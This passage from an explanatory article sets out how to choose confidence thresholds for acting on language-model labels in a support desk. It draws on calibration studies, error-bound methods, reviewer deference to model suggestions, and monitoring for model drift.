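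The option of asking a person changes the threshold. If a review costs *r* and always gives the right answer, acting without one makes sense only when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *r*, or:

*p* > 1 − *r*/*F*

With *F* = 20, *M* = 1 and *r* = 0.2, the desk should act automatically at probabilities above 99%, leave the account alone below 20%, and send everything in between to staff. The option of review raises the threshold for automatic action from 95.2% to 99%. C. K. Chow analysed this kind of trade-off between errors and rejections in 1957 and 1970, in work on character recognition cited in *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025).

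Estimates of the harm from errors are often the weakest input. Bureaucracy Times reports that of the 267 terminated veterans' contracts that reached a settlement, 150 cost the government nothing to end and the other 117 cost about $10.6 million in total, an average of roughly $91,000. Using those payments as *F* would give a low threshold, but they don't include the harm to a patient when nobody maintains a ceiling lift.

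The 95.2% threshold applies to each label, and some labels can fall below it even when the average is above it. In the example, 98.8% of the labels accepted after one grounding check are grounded. If nine-tenths of them have an error rate of only 0.1%, the remaining tenth must have an error rate of about 11.5%, and the desk shouldn't act on those labels without review. To find them, it needs a trustworthy confidence score for each ticket.

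### Is 90% confidence right 90% of the time?

*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested confidence scores on 18 labelling tasks with 7,977 items, on subjects such as stance, politeness and misinformation. It compared 19 language models with Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns a choice and a probability for every permitted label but no free text. The services running the language models returned no usable token probabilities, so Ibrahim and Zaki prompted the models for a confidence score from 0 to 100.

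They measured calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy. Their measure groups answers into 15 bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, with more weight for bands that contain more answers:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band) × |accuracy − average confidence|

A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. Jev's median score across tasks was 0.157, better than 16 of the 19 language models. The other three, all Claude models, did better, the best with 0.066.

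When Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, it was right on 81.5% of items in the median task. The researchers had predicted at least 85%. Suppose the support desk got the same 81.5% and closed accounts at this seemingly cautious threshold. If wrongly closing an account is 20 times as bad as wrongly leaving one open, the average loss per label would be 0.185 × 20 = 3.7 if the desk acted, more than four times the loss of about 0.8 if it didn't.

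Jev did much worse on one task, rating the empathy in messages from people supporting others online. Of its high-confidence answers, 38.3% were right, compared with 37.1% if it had always chosen the most common label.

A stronger model wouldn't have helped with those items. All 19 language models had F1 scores between 20.6 and 31.4 on empathy, below the 33.3 for random guessing. A small model trained on labelled examples had scored 71.6 on the same task in 2023, so the labels do follow a pattern, but the prompt apparently didn't convey it. The toxicity study had a similar problem, as the models stayed confident even with the wrong definition.

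Confidence was more useful for saving money. When Ibrahim and Zaki kept Jev's confident answers and sent the rest to a language model, the combination matched or beat the language model alone at a quarter to half the cost. This helps a team decide which labels to send to a more expensive model, but it doesn't show that confident labels are safe to act on without human review.

The test also used samples balanced across classes, unlike most real traffic. A team therefore has to compare confidence with accuracy on its own tickets, separately for each label that triggers an action. It should look closely at labels just above the planned threshold, because nearly perfect accuracy at 99% confidence can make the whole group above 90% look accurate even when labels at 91% are often wrong.

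### Thresholds with a guarantee

Some methods set the threshold from gold labels and promise a limit on errors. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HyPAC*, use two thresholds on an uncertainty score. A fast model labels the items with low scores, a slower reasoning model labels those in the middle, and people label the rest. To choose the thresholds, the method collects gold labels for a calibration sample and calculates an upper bound on the error rate for each possible pair:

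upper bound = estimated error rate + *z* × *s* / √*m*

Here *m* is the size of the sample, *s* is the standard deviation of the errors, and *z* is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The method keeps the pairs whose upper bound is within the permitted error rate, then picks the cheapest.

Suppose the limit is 5% and 3% of the labels in the sample are wrong. With 1,000 tickets, the upper bound on the error rate is 3.9%, so the thresholds pass. With 100 tickets, the bound is 5.8%, so they fail and the desk has to send more tickets to people. On a set of maths problems, Zeng and colleagues cut the cost by 78.5% compared with using only human answers, while keeping the error rate below 5%. They also found that uncertainty scores based on the model's internal probabilities were more reliable than scores the model stated in words.

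The guarantee covers the average error rate across all items, including those that people label, and the method counts every human label as correct. If half of the tickets go to people and the overall error rate is 5%, then 10% of the automatic labels are wrong. That satisfies the guarantee, but the automatic labels are only 90% accurate, and the desk needs 95.2% for closing accounts. A team that wants to act on the automatic labels should set the limit for those labels alone.

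The printed formula also fails when the sample contains no errors. The standard deviation is then zero, so the upper bound is also zero, even though the true error rate could still be as high as about 1% after zero errors in 300 items. Zeng and colleagues mention other bounds that hold for small samples, which are better when errors are rare. Their experiments covered maths, general knowledge, logic and programming, so the savings might be quite different for tickets or medical notes.

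Conformal prediction, a related family of methods, returns a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A pipeline could act whenever the set contains only one label, but this rate is also an average over all tickets, so single labels can be wrong more than 10% of the time. For example, if half of the tickets get a single label and the sets for the other half always include the right one, 20% of the single labels can be wrong.

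All these guarantees depend on new tickets resembling the calibration sample. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports using thresholds to save money and to decide what people should review first. It supports using thresholds to trigger costly actions only when a team has measured the errors among the labels it would act on, and keeps measuring them.

### When the queue is too long

Every label that fails a check or a threshold goes into a queue for human review. In the example with one grounding check, 7,776 of the 100,000 labels end up in the queue, which is 259 hours of work at two minutes each. A second, independent check would add 1,891 labels to the queue, and almost half of those would be correct.

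If tickets arrive faster than staff can review them, staff will have to hurry or leave some unread. A team should decide in advance what happens to the unread ones. When a wrong label could cause serious harm, the safe choice is usually to do nothing until someone has looked. Officials reportedly ordered the opposite for the unfinished contract reviews. Some actions can't wait, however. A medical message labeled urgent should go to a nurse even if nobody has confirmed the label.

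*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), which concerns labels for online shops, treats human review both as a way to abstain and as a source of new labels. The desk can use the labels from its own review queue to improve definitions and examples, but they can't replace the random audit, because the queue isn't a random sample.

### Reviewers who agree with the machine

Human review of a label helps only if the reviewer sometimes disagrees with it. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), which describes a method for labelling historical documents, cites a 2025 study by Schroeder and colleagues in which annotators saw a language model's labels before choosing their own. Seeing the labels made the annotators more confident but no faster, and they tended to defer to the model.

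Suppose 1,000 account closures go to review and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer who reads each ticket independently might catch 90 of the errors. If the reviewer instead accepts the model's label on half of those 90, the review catches only 45. In both cases, the log shows human approval for every account closed.

The desk can measure how often reviewers catch wrong labels by adding deliberately mislabeled tickets to the queue and blocking any action on them. If reviewers catch 30 out of 50, their catch rate is about 60%, with a plausible range of 46% to 74%. Some of the planted errors should look like the model's real mistakes, because people will easily spot an absurd label.

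For high-stakes actions, reviewers can choose a label before they see the model's. This takes longer than approving a suggestion, but it keeps their judgment independent of the model's. When the two labels differ, another person can decide. Reviewers also need to see the whole thread, not just the passage the model quoted.

### Making mistakes cheaper

The threshold depends on how much harm a wrong action does, and a team can often reduce that harm. The desk could write to the customer and close the account a week later if nobody objects, rather than closing it at once. If this prevents 90% of the harm from wrong closures, *F* falls from 20 to 2, and the threshold for starting the process falls from 95.2% to 66.7%.

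This works only if customers see and understand the message. Those who don't read their email, or don't speak the language well, will lose their accounts more often. Appeals have the same limitation, because people can contest only the decisions they know about. A customer whose complaint the pipeline labelled "not urgent" may never learn why nobody replied. Having few appeals is therefore weak evidence that the labels are good.

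Some actions that look reversible can't be fully undone. In March 2025, the Department of Veterans Affairs withdrew some of its terminations of contracts supporting a new medical records system. Many of the companies had already laid off staff, according to Federal News Network's *VA cuts support work for new EHR after canceling hundreds of contracts* (2025). These terminations came before Lavingia's tool, but the same could happen after an automated decision.

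### When the model or the messages change

An error rate measured in January may be wrong by June because, as *OLAF* (Imran and Zaman, 2026) points out, a provider can update a model without changing its name. The paper suggests keeping 50 to 100 items that at least two experts have labelled with good agreement. Whenever the model, prompt or settings change, the team reruns the labelling on these items and compares the results with the old ones. It also makes sense to do this on a schedule, because the provider may not announce an update.

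Imran and Zaman have not yet tested this proposal, and such a small set will mostly reveal large changes. Suppose an update breaks seven labels out of 100 and fixes two. Accuracy falls by five points, but a split at least that uneven among nine changed labels would occur 18% of the time even if the update made no real difference. Using a few hundred items would make the result clearer, especially if they include many examples of the labels that trigger actions with serious consequences.

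A fixed set also can't reveal changes in incoming messages. If the company starts selling a new product, the old tickets won't mention it, and the model may still label them perfectly. Random audits of new messages can catch this, and so can monitoring for sudden changes in how often each label appears or how many labels fail a check. Imran and Zaman warn against using confidence to select items for review when calibration is poor, so a team should test calibration again after any major change.

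The desk needs a way to switch off individual actions when one of these signals appears. It could keep using the labels to sort tickets, where a mistake wastes a few minutes, but send every account closure to a person until a new audit is complete.
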